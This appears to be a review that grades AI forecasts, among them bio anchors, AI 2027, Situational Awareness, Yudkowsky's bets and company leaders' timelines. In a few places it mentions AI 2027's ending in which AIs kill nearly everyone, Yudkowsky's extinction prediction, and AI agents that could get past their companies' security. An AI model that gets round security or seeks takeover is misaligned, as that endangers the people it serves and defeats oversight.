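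The model was also overconfident. It gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as many forecasters' current medians. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had objected that it used single values instead of ranges for uncertain quantities.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, had rejected the whole method in 2021. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks no such approach has appeared, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before the 2050s. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* defends the objection, arguing that the hard part was estimating how much computation human-level AI needs and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Alexander thinks her estimate matches progress so far quite well. Neither side can prove its case until human-level AI exists and somebody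 can measure how much computation it took.

### Two scenarios by Daniel Kokotajlo

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story that describes each year from 2022 to 2026. He later worked at OpenAI. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) concede that the story got many things wrong but call it "surprisingly successful". They credit it with predicting step-by-step reasoning by AI models, extra computation at the time of answering, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million.

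Kokotajlo compiled that list of successes himself. Jonny Spicer, a reader who checked the items for 2022 to 2024 in early 2025, judged more than half of them completely correct, a better rate than any outside grader gave Kurzweil. Some of the errors came from expecting progress to be slower than it was. In the story, AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero finished among the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. Kokotajlo also expected AI propaganda to have a large effect, but he has since acknowledged that it was less effective than he had feared.

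The scenario is famous partly because it was accurate, so it is weak evidence of how accurate scenarios usually are. *AI 2027* is a better test, because it was widely read before anyone could know whether it would come true. Kokotajlo, Alexander, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates programming early in 2027 and then uses its AIs to speed up AI research. By the end of the year it has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every mental task. In one ending, the AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control.

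The *AI 2027* team considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median slipped from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and Alexander suggested reading the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the team tried to get the main points right and then had to fill in details that were individually unlikely, such as the AIs' specific goals, which they gave a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

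### Grading by pace

A scenario this detailed allows a grader to do more than count hits and misses. For each measurable item, the grader can compare how long the scenario took to reach a value with how long reality took:

pace multiplier = scenario's wait ÷ actual wait

The pace multiplier is the inverse of the timing ratio. A multiplier of 0.65 means that events are moving at 65 percent of the scenario's speed, a timing ratio of about 1.5. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. The scenario had valuations of $500 billion two months later, in June 2025, but OpenAI took six months to reach that figure, in October. On this rough count, its valuation moved at a third of the scenario's pace. The scenario's authors estimated 44 percent.

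AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the group's first grading of its own scenario, puts overall progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. That figure comes from averaging within each category first and then across categories. Averaging the 15 predictions one by one gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, because seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The group prefers the lower figure, though it is less favorable to the scenario, because it was most uncertain about what AI could do with a given amount of computing power, and those seven predictions do little to test that.

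| Item | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Lead of the top AI company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Coding time horizon, against the intended curve | on pace | 1.04 times the pace |
| Coding time horizon, against the published graph | on pace | 0.66 times the pace |

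The last two rows describe the same data. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model can complete at a given success rate, here 80 percent. METR, a group that tests AI models, publishes these figures. The graph first shared with the forecast contained an error and rose faster than the forecasting model's curves usually did. AI was slightly ahead of a typical curve from that model but well behind the original graph, which a strict grader would use.

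Scores on SWE-bench had started at 72 percent, so by mid-2025 AI had made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review from October, was more favorable. It accepted scores from models that made several attempts in parallel, which had reached 82 percent by the end of September, and concluded that the predictions for August had come true about a month late. Readers objected that a month's delay on a forecast of four or five months is 20 to 25 percent too slow. One doubted that parallel attempts should count, and estimated that even with them progress was at least a third slower than forecast, and perhaps 60 percent slower. The forecasters' own verdict was harsher than the review's and close to the critics'.

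The most disputed figure was for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research on AI software. Kokotajlo and his coauthors estimated that it had grown at 17 percent of the pace in their scenario. The blog Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast and had barely moved. Kokotajlo replied that he and his coauthors had overestimated uplift when they published the scenario. After lowering that estimate, they thought uplift at the end of 2025 was about where the scenario had begun, having risen about as steeply as they expected from a lower start. The pace multiplier assumes that the scenario and reality start from the same point, so it exaggerates the delay when reality starts lower.

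The authors also judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on schedule. They had predicted that AI agents for everyday errands would impress people but fail to catch on, and that programming agents would transform their users' work. Both predictions held up well. Others were easy, and the authors admit that one long passage on how companies train models was already true when they published it. Readers complained that words such as "frequently" were too vague to grade.

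The authors converted the pace into dates by dividing the time from publication to each event in the scenario by 0.65. In the scenario, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence takes place during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, it would take place 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, they estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

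Whether progress at 65 percent of the scenario's pace counts as over-forecasting depends on what Kokotajlo and Lifland expected. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 for events the scenario placed in 2027, so he expected about 70 percent of its pace. Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer was 2030, and the scenario had one in March 2027, so he expected 40 percent or less. If a steady pace is a fair basis for comparison, then by their own medians Kokotajlo was almost exactly right about 2025 and Lifland was too cautious. A reader who took the title, AI 2027, as the forecast would say that both expected too much.

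### How the authors changed their dates

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, regraded the scenario in August and estimated that events had moved at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace. Part of the increase from their earlier estimate came from changing what they graded. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the missed SWE-bench prediction, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on schedule. They also began to estimate uplift separately for public models and models used inside companies.

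The largest error was about public attention. The scenario predicted that AI would rise in a survey of what concerns people most, but it did not. The authors wonder whether they chose a poor measure, because AI seems much more prominent to them than it did a year earlier. The survey is better evidence than the impressions of people who work on AI. But public attention has little bearing on how fast AI advances, so including it in their estimate of the pace of progress makes their forecast dates later than they need to be.

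In the scenario, the Chinese government also recognizes AI's importance in mid-2026, merges the country's AI projects and makes buying computing power a priority. None of this seems to have happened, although the AI Futures Project found that Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, close to the six months in the scenario. The American companies' security was weaker than in the scenario, because their own AI agents could get past it.

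AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than its earlier model, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less in the meantime. Three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed some of this because time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half, and revenue from programming agents had risen sharply.

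| Date of statement | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

From December onwards, the dates are for an "automated coder", an AI system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to program. The dates in the first row are for similar but harder milestones, so the shift during 2025 was larger than it looks. The ranges are also wide. In August, Lifland gave a 10 percent chance of a date before June 2027 and a 10 percent chance of one after October 2070.

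The shifts in 2025 led the AI sceptic Gary Marcus to declare the forecast dead. "AGI ain't actually coming in 2027," he wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, noting that even Kokotajlo now doubted it would arrive this decade. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved sharply the other way in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this they calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had forecast. In August, even Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of this happening so soon at less than 4 percent.

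All of them now expect that in 2027 there will be an AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff, unless someone deliberately slows development. METR's estimate is uncertain, and the authors say they wrote the post in a hurry. But if it is right, the forecasters' worst error about AI's abilities since April 2025 was pushing their dates back. The deadline for the scenario's main prediction is the end of 2027.

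### Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, also a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He based his argument on trends in effective computation, which he expected to grow tenfold a year, with more computing power and better algorithms each contributing half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. That rate is far above Cotra's 3.6-fold and close to the 10.7-fold that Crox used. Aschenbrenner had four more years of data than Cotra, including the boom that followed ChatGPT.

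Nathan Delisle checked these growth rates in June 2025 and found them roughly supported, though individual models were up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend. Jamie Harris reviewed the essay more broadly in March 2026. AI had reached the test scores Aschenbrenner expected, but Harris did not see the shocking leap in experience the essay described. Revenue was also lower than the roughly $100 billion a year Aschenbrenner had sketched, and the most generous figure Harris could find was $60 billion.

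A third reviewer assessed eight of the essay's claims in mid-2026. The reviewer judged three to be on track: models outperforming college graduates at knowledge work, the growth of effective computation, and investment heading towards a trillion dollars, which was ahead of schedule. Two were too early to judge. The reviewer left two others open, that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and that the US government would launch its own project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028. The first looks more likely since METR's estimate. The government has become more involved in AI but has no such project.

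The one clear miss was Aschenbrenner's expectation that open-source models would fade as American companies kept their methods secret. Chinese companies were publishing models three to six months behind the best private ones, at a fraction of the price. A reader disputed the verdict because the very best models are still private and investors are paying heavily for that lead. The grader acknowledged grading the broader claim, because Aschenbrenner's advice to guard AI models like state secrets depends on it. A lead of a few months only delays a rival's access to the technology.

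### Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky has been forecasting longer than anyone else in this group and is the most pessimistic about the outcome. In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued against deferring to Yudkowsky's estimates of the danger because his record was mixed. In 1999 Yudkowsky had expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, with human extinction as the likely result. In 2001 he thought his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Neither happened, and the timing ratio for the second prediction, using 2010 as the predicted date, is already at least 2.8.

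Garfinkel's third example was Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky argued that a small project with a few key insights and modest computing power might suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Large companies have instead developed AI gradually, using enormous amounts of computing power.

Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the first two forecasts and had long since told readers to disregard everything he wrote before 2002. They also complained that Garfinkel had gone looking for failures. Both points are fair and limit what the list can show about Yudkowsky's accuracy. Neither rebuts Garfinkel's argument about deference, since a person who asks others to trust his judgement on AI can expect them to look up his earlier judgements. The 2008 debate is the strongest item because Yudkowsky was an adult specialist by then, but it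 has become harder to score. The top companies are within two months of each other, which looks nothing like Yudkowsky's lone project, but he also argued that AI would speed up its own development, and METR's estimate suggests that this has begun.

A fairer test came in November 2021, when Yudkowsky debated Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected progress to be smoother and easier to predict. They looked for a question on which their forecasts would differ, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level. He specified that he meant the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", so that the outcome would not depend on whether the program was open source. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest "gets gold" at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025.

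In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky had given this twice the probability that Christiano did, so he gained one bit on Christiano on the logarithmic score. If no AI had managed it, Christiano would have gained about 0.13 bits on him. But on the figures they gave, both men had thought failure was more likely, which the AI Forecast Ledger's "hit" for Yudkowsky doesn't show. Yudkowsky's Brier score was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, both worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50 percent. Many participants in a forecasting tournament held the year after the two men made their forecasts were even further off.

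Christiano had also given 4 percent to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of these contests. He defined that in advance as the sixth problem, or as the third if the third was in combinatorics and the sixth in algebra. In 2024 that exception applied. Google DeepMind's system solved the sixth, which only five contestants had managed, but failed on the third. In 2025 both companies' systems failed on the sixth. By his definition, then, these systems did not solve the hardest problem at either contest, although Google DeepMind's would have in 2024 if he had defined it as the problem the fewest people solved.

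Yudkowsky's main prediction is that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods will kill everyone. This prediction has no deadline, and a test score cannot settle it. Being right about an olympiad is some evidence that he judges the speed of AI progress well, but much weaker evidence that he is right about what such an AI would do.

### Whether the errors point the same way

Forecasters who expect transformative AI soon have both overestimated and underestimated what AI can do. Yudkowsky expected far too much of the 2000s. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected too much of 2025, then moved their forecast dates later just before progress accelerated. Cotra expected too little over a longer period, and Yudkowsky and Christiano expected too little of AI in mathematics. Recent forecasters outside the group leaned towards expecting too little. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped.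 Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts for the previous 18 months and found that nearly everybody had underestimated progress.

Financial forecasts have tended to be too low. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was higher than *AI 2027* had predicted, and by spring 2026 its authors thought the leading companies' revenue was even further ahead of the scenario. Valuations, which had lagged, were by then about on trend. Investment exceeded Aschenbrenner's forecast. His revenue estimate was too high when Harris checked it, but it was far bolder than the one in *AI 2027*. Cotra, who was very wrong about algorithms, came close on how much companies would spend.

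On politics and public opinion, nearly every error so far has been to expect too much or too soon. AI propaganda, China's awakening to AI and the surge of public concern had not arrived on schedule. The government project that Aschenbrenner predicted has not appeared either, though his deadline has not passed. Kokotajlo's early prediction of chip export controls is the main exception. The forecasters also expected the AI industry to be more concentrated than it has been. *AI 2027* put one company well ahead of its rivals, and *Situational Awareness* predicted that open models would fall behind.

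These mistakes are connected. Alexander helped write *AI 2027* and reviewed Cotra's forecast, Kokotajlo has praised her model, and Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both worked at OpenAI. The two scenarios also make a similar assumption about how governments behave. In *AI 2027*, officials become deeply involved because they see how capable the systems are, and Aschenbrenner expected them to take over for much the same reason. So far, AI has advanced at close to the speed these writers expected, but governments have taken longer to respond.

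## Forecasts by the heads of AI companies and leading researchers

The heads of AI companies expect much the same future as Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner do. Their forecasts could be unusually well informed, because they can try models that nobody outside their companies has seen, or unusually self-serving, because they sell the technology. Elon Musk has missed more deadlines than the others, mostly with forecasts about driverless cars.

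### Driverless Teslas

In September 2013 Musk said that within three years Tesla's cars should be able to drive 90 percent of their miles by themselves. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years. In January 2016 he posted that in "~2 years" an owner in Los Angeles should be able to summon a car from New York. Fortune (2022) listed this forecast among his wildest. He also promised a demonstration drive between the two cities by the end of 2017. Tesla missed that deadline, and in February 2018 Musk said the drive was six months away at most. Tesla missed that deadline too.

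From 2018 onwards, Musk usually predicted full self-driving by the end of the current year or the next. In February 2019 he said Tesla would have the technology for a fully self-driving car by the end of that year, though regulators might delay its release (Newcomb, 2019, *Tesla's Self-Driving Cars Are Almost Ready to Pick You Up*). Two months later he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. He made similar forecasts every year from 2020 to 2023, and in 2023 he added, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time."

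Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat of each car. It began removing the monitors in January 2026, and by November it was running driverless taxis in eight cities in Texas and Florida. On 4 December, Texas had 1,958 registered Tesla robotaxis, about 0.2 percent of the million that Musk had expected for 2020. The cars that Tesla sells to the public still need a driver to watch the road.

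Musk has made more than thirty dated forecasts about self-driving cars since 2013, and at least 28 have failed. The two that clearly came true were for events no more than about three months away. One was that a car would drive itself from the factory to its buyer in June 2025.

In October 2024 Musk expected Tesla's unsupervised driving to start in Texas and California in 2025. If the taxi service counts, it started in Texas about a month late, a timing ratio of just over 1, but Tesla still has none in California. Judged on that forecast alone, he would seem a good judge of the subject. A fair assessment has to include his earlier forecasts, because a person who predicts "next year" every year will eventually be nearly right.

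Musk often named regulators as the main uncertainty. But Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, now gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week and operates in 15 large American cities, so regulators were willing to allow driverless cars. Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo also measures distances with lasers, and Tesla's software took much longer to become safe enough to drive without supervision.

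### AI smarter than any person

In April 2024 Musk told the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). KSL's *Tesla's Musk predicts AI will be smarter than the smartest human*, a Reuters report of the same interview, gives the looser "next year, or by 2026". Someone grading the forecast from that report alone might have given him another year.

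jessicata judged the forecast "mostly false", adding that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to grade. Musk himself kept moving the date. In 2025 he said that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year, and if not, then in 2026 "for sure". On 31 August 2026 he posted that AI would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, objects that Musk had simply pushed the old prediction back two years. That is mostly fair, although the new version leaves out anything that requires handling physical objects. Three weeks later, according to Jin (2026), in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*, Musk was again predicting that AI would surpass people in every field, by the end of 2027 or by 2028 at the latest.

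He has also made longer forecasts. In April 2024 he guessed that AI as a whole would exceed all humans combined in five years. In July 2026 he again gave five years, this time for AI to pass human intelligence (Ingham, 2026, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*). If he meant the same event both times, his predicted date moved from 2029 to 2031.

### Amodei on code

In March 2025, Dario Amodei forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. He was answering a question about jobs, and the transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), shows that he expected programmers to stay useful for a while, deciding what a program should do and checking whether its design was secure. He thought AI would eventually take over these "little islands" as well.

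After the six months had passed, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found that the forecast was nowhere near true across the industry. Amodei's defence has since changed. In September 2025, according to Redwood Research, he said that Anthropic's model Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code, and that people thought he was wrong because Anthropic had not fired 90 percent of its engineers. Redwood pointed out that 70 percent is very different from 90. In October, Amodei called the forecast "absolutely true". Early in 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it had come true "at least at some places", but that the share of lines of code written by AI was "a very weak criterion".

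In Patel's interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei also describes the scale he would prefer. It runs from AI writing 90 percent of the lines to writing all of them, then to doing 90 percent of whole tasks, including testing and setting up systems, and then all of today's tasks. The last step is a 90 percent fall in demand for software engineers, which he also expects. Fortune reported his next forecast, made at Davos in January 2026, that AI might do most of software engineers' work in six to twelve months. The twelve months end in January 2027.

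The second half of Amodei's March 2025 forecast was that AI "may" be writing essentially all code within a year, but many reports dropped the "may". If Boris Cherny was right in January 2026 that AI wrote nearly all of Anthropic's code, Amodei missed the nearer deadline at his own company, which he had given with more confidence, and met the later one. Going by Daring Fireball's verdict a year after the forecast, the timing ratio for the 90 percent mark outside Anthropic is at most about 2.7.

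### OpenAI's agents and research intern

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, might join the workforce in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss. A lenient grader could mark it correct, because programming agents did change the way many programmers worked that year. OpenAI's own figures suggest a later date. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents in the company's research organisation worked fewer total hours than its people did until June 2026. By mid-August they worked 3.1 days for every human workday. If that crossover counts as joining the workforce, agents joined about half a year late at the company best placed to make the forecast come true. However, the hours agents work don't measure how much they accomplish, because an agent can run all night without producing anything useful.

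In October 2025 Altman also announced targets of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. Cawley (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* that he called them plausible. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first target. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

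Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI applied its own metrics. According to the same report, over the previous six months people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Human interns need guidance too, so this doesn't disprove the claim. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, had told The Information in July that he would already choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks.

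The intern was a goal for OpenAI as well as a forecast. The company could assign staff and computers to it and decide what counted as success, whereas Hinton had no control over how hospitals read scans. Meeting such a target on time is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than correctly forecasting when something outside the forecaster's control will happen.

OpenAI has also underestimated AI progress. In 2025 it wrote that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. By the summer of 2026, AI had settled well-known open problems in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had made a much bolder forecast about mathematics.

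### Hassabis, Legg and Hinton

Demis Hassabis, who founded the AI company DeepMind (now part of Google) with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, said in 2025 that AGI was probably three to five years away, which would mean 2028 to 2030. To meet his test, an AI would have to come up with something like relativity from what Einstein knew, or pose a problem as deep as the Riemann hypothesis rather than just solve an existing one. AI Forecast Ledger tracks a different statement of his, that AGI is five to ten years away. The two ranges barely overlap, so a grader's verdict may depend on which one they use.

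Legg has long given AGI an even chance of arriving by about 2028. In 2025 he remarked that this "now means" a 50 percent chance in the next three years. Keeping a fixed date is more informative than always saying "twenty years away", because the forecast will eventually fail or succeed. His forecast also shows a weakness of the timing ratio. If AGI arrives in 2035, someone who named 2028 in 2011 will have waited 24 years instead of 17, a ratio of 1.4, while someone who named it in 2025 will have waited ten years instead of three, a ratio of 3.3. Both would be wrong by seven years, though the second person had fourteen more years of evidence.

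In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton advised against training more radiologists, assuming that hospitals would need fewer of them once software read scans well. The number of radiologists in the United States has grown since then, and AI Forecast Ledger cites a projection that it will grow by about another quarter by 2055 and still fall short of demand. Hinton's timing ratio on jobs is at least 2.

The table lists the main forecasts, with outcomes as of 5 December 2026.

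| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Kind of claim | Outcome | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, January 2016 | A Tesla drives itself across the country to its owner | about January 2018 | physical machine | not yet | at least 5.4 |
| Musk, February 2019 | Fully self-driving Tesla | end of 2019 | physical machine | cars on sale still need supervision | at least 9.0 |
| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | end of 2020 | physical machine | about 2,000 registered in Texas | at least 4.5 |
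| Hinton, 2016 | AI beats radiologists, so stop training them | 2021 | ability and jobs | more radiologists than before | at least 2.0 on jobs |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | end of 2025 | ability | not yet, by his own later dates | at least 1.5 |
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents join the workforce | end of 2025 | adoption | summer 2026 at OpenAI, by hours worked | about 1.5 |
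| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | adoption | between October 2025 and January 2026 at Anthropic | 1.6 to 2.3 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | adoption | by January 2026 at Anthropic | 0.9 or less |
| Altman, October 2025 | Automated research intern | September 2026 | ability | met, by OpenAI's measurements | about 1.0 |
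| Amodei, March 2025 | Nobel-level AI in many fields, 70 to 80% confident | 2027 to 2029 | ability | open | |
| Hassabis, 2025 | AGI | 2028 to 2030 | ability | open | |
| Legg, 2025 | Even chance of AGI | 2028 | ability | open | |

### Abilities, adoption and machines

Forecasts about physical machines have the worst ratios by far, and the two settled forecasts about what models can do look best. But Musk made every forecast about machines in the table, so the gap may be due to him as much as to the subject. The ratios for newer forecasts have also had less time to grow. Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any person within 21 months, and only 32 months have passed since then, so the lower bound on that ratio can only be about 1.5 so far, however long AI really takes.

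Comparing how the same forecast turned out in different places avoids both problems. Developers everywhere could use Claude, but AI was writing 90 percent of the code at Anthropic sooner than in the industry as a whole. Amodei attributes this to two fast exponentials, one for what models can do and a later one for how widely people use them. A large company has to get legal approval, change its security permissions and rewrite old systems before its programmers can use a new tool. He says individual developers and small start-ups adopt Claude Code many months before large companies do.

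Patel calls this explanation "cope". He argues that an AI should be easier to take on than a new employee, because it can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and a firm can copy one it has already tested. Companies hire people all the time, so if they are slower to adopt AI, the models must still lack something. The differences between customers support Amodei, because the start-up and the enterprise have the same model and adopt it at different speeds. But Patel has a point about the overall level of use, which may be low everywhere because models still lack abilities that employees have.

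Amodei and Musk now treat physical work separately. Amodei forecast Nobel-level systems that could do anything a person can do on a computer, but noted that the physical world imposes restrictions. Musk's August 2026 forecast excluded work that requires "shaping atoms", which is sensible given the record of forecasts about self-driving cars over the previous ten years.

### Conviction or commercial interest

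A sincere enthusiast and a salesman will both name dates that are too early, so the direction of these errors cannot show their cause. Marcus thinks Musk's motive is plain because Musk's errors so often raise his companies' share prices. flyingpenguin's *Technopuff of Broken Promises*, a hostile blog post, matches Musk's promises with Tesla's business dealings, such as the capital Tesla raised ten days after he predicted a million robotaxis. But Musk has made so many forecasts that some would have come shortly before a share sale by chance. A proper test would compare the dates of all his forecasts with those of all the sales.

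Comparing what a company tells different audiences is more revealing, because a false statement to a regulator has more serious consequences than an optimistic one to the public. The same blog reports that Tesla's lawyers told California's vehicle regulator in writing that the product would remain driver assistance, while Musk was telling investors that the driver would soon be optional. When investors sued Tesla over his forecasts, its lawyers called them "corporate puffery", meaning optimism too vague for anyone to rely on. In September 2024 the judge agreed and dismissed the case.

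Anthropic officially forecast that powerful AI would emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027", slightly earlier than the range Amodei gave in his talk. If he were exaggerating only when he spoke off the cuff, the written forecast should have been more cautious. OpenAI's written forecast of very small discoveries was too cautious, which is hard to explain as salesmanship.

Musk and Amodei also held strong views about AI before they had AI companies to promote. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. Amodei says he has believed since 2017 that models improve mainly with more computing power and data, and when he first saw the evidence in 2019 he gave it even odds. Such conviction leads people to start AI companies, which then gives them a financial reason to keep saying the same thing. Nobody can separate the effects of conviction and financial interest by looking only at people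 who have both.

Researchers who share the outlook but do not work for the companies make a better comparison. In late 2025 Kokotajlo (who had left OpenAI), Lifland and Redwood's author all expected AI to automate programming or research engineering between late 2029 and early 2032. Anthropic expected something at least as difficult three to five years sooner. Commercial pressure may explain part of that gap, and part may arise because the most optimistic people join AI companies. Former employees are an imperfect control because they may keep shares in their old employer.

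A later date isn't necessarily more accurate, however. Kokotajlo and Lifland have since moved their own dates to 2027. If they are right, the companies' forecasts will have been more accurate than the outsiders', whatever the companies' motives. Benjamin Todd also scored recent forecasts and found company leaders only slightly too optimistic.

Private knowledge is another possible reason. Someone who has seen an unreleased model might make forecasts that come true first inside the company and later outside it, as Amodei's did. But inside information should also have kept him from wrongly claiming that the forecast had already come true at Anthropic, which Redwood disputed after talking to employees there. Amodei may have had only a vague sense of the figure, or may have been thinking of his most advanced teams. In either case his wording was loose, and Redwood suspects that the incentive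 to look right made it looser. Publishing the figure and how staff measured it in the formal report that accompanies each new model would remove the ambiguity.

Redwood adds that Anthropic also has a reason to avoid hype. Its plan for limiting catastrophic risks depends on people trusting what it says about its models, so failing to admit that its early 2027 date was wrong would hurt the company. In September 2026 Altman admitted that a year earlier he had not thought OpenAI was on a short path to superintelligence, but said that it now might be. Marcus dismissed this, since Altman had been praising GPT-5 as able to do anything a person with a PhD could. The two statements are compatible, because a model with the knowledge of a PhD is far short of superintelligence, but Altman's remark also conveniently makes recent progress sound dramatic.

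Spending is harder to fake than a forecast. Marcus twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars against his forecasts and got no reply, but we can infer little from this because the sum is small for someone as rich as Musk. By one critic's figure, OpenAI has signed agreements to buy $750 billion of computing power through 2030, which suggests that it believes its forecasts, even if much of the money belongs to other people. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic does not buy more if AGI is so close. Amodei's distinction between ability and adoption offers one possible answer, because a company pays for its computers out of revenue, and revenue depends on how fast customers adopt the models. Anthropic would also buy less if its managers privately expected AGI later than they say. Its internal budgets would show which date it plans around.

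## Forecasts by AI sceptics

Gary Marcus, who offered to bet against Musk, had made forecasts of his own, mostly about what AI would fail to do. Marcus thinks that neural networks, the programs behind today's AI, will not reach general intelligence however much data they learn from, unless researchers combine them with older methods that handle symbols according to rules. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, considers language models a dead end, though not neural networks in general. Rodney Brooks mainly doubts that new technology spreads as fast as its promoters say. Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter, doubts that AI companies can become profitable.

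A person can hold any one of these views without the others. Amodei, for example, agrees with Brooks that adoption lags behind ability, but he expects language models to do almost everything Marcus says they can't.

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published his forecasts on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every New Year's Day since. They cover driverless cars, robots and AI, and space travel. He dated most of them "no earlier than" a given year and some "by" a given year. He labelled a few "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050, when he will be 95. He based the dates on his belief that research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people make mistakes by assuming they move together.

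In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, his eighth review of his 2018 forecasts, Brooks (2026) concluded that they had held up well but had been a little too optimistic, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. A few months later, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he graded seven more forecasts before their dates had arrived, which left 19 open.

| Forecast | Brooks's date | Outcome by December 2026 | Direction of error |
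|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city | not before 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco, 2024, with remote help | too late, unless remote help rules it out |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | not before 2028 | Waymo in 15 | none so far |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | not before 2027 | under 8.5% in 2025 | correct, but far too hopeful |
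| A "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | language models, 2023 | none |
| Conversational agent with long-term memory, in use | 2025 | not yet, in Brooks's view | too early |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | not before 2028 | no solid demonstration of even one kind | correct, but too hopeful |
| Robot that carries parcels from van to hallway, in use | not before 2028 | no plausible demonstration | correct, but too hopeful |
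| Tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week | 2022 to 2026 | both companies have paused flights | too early |

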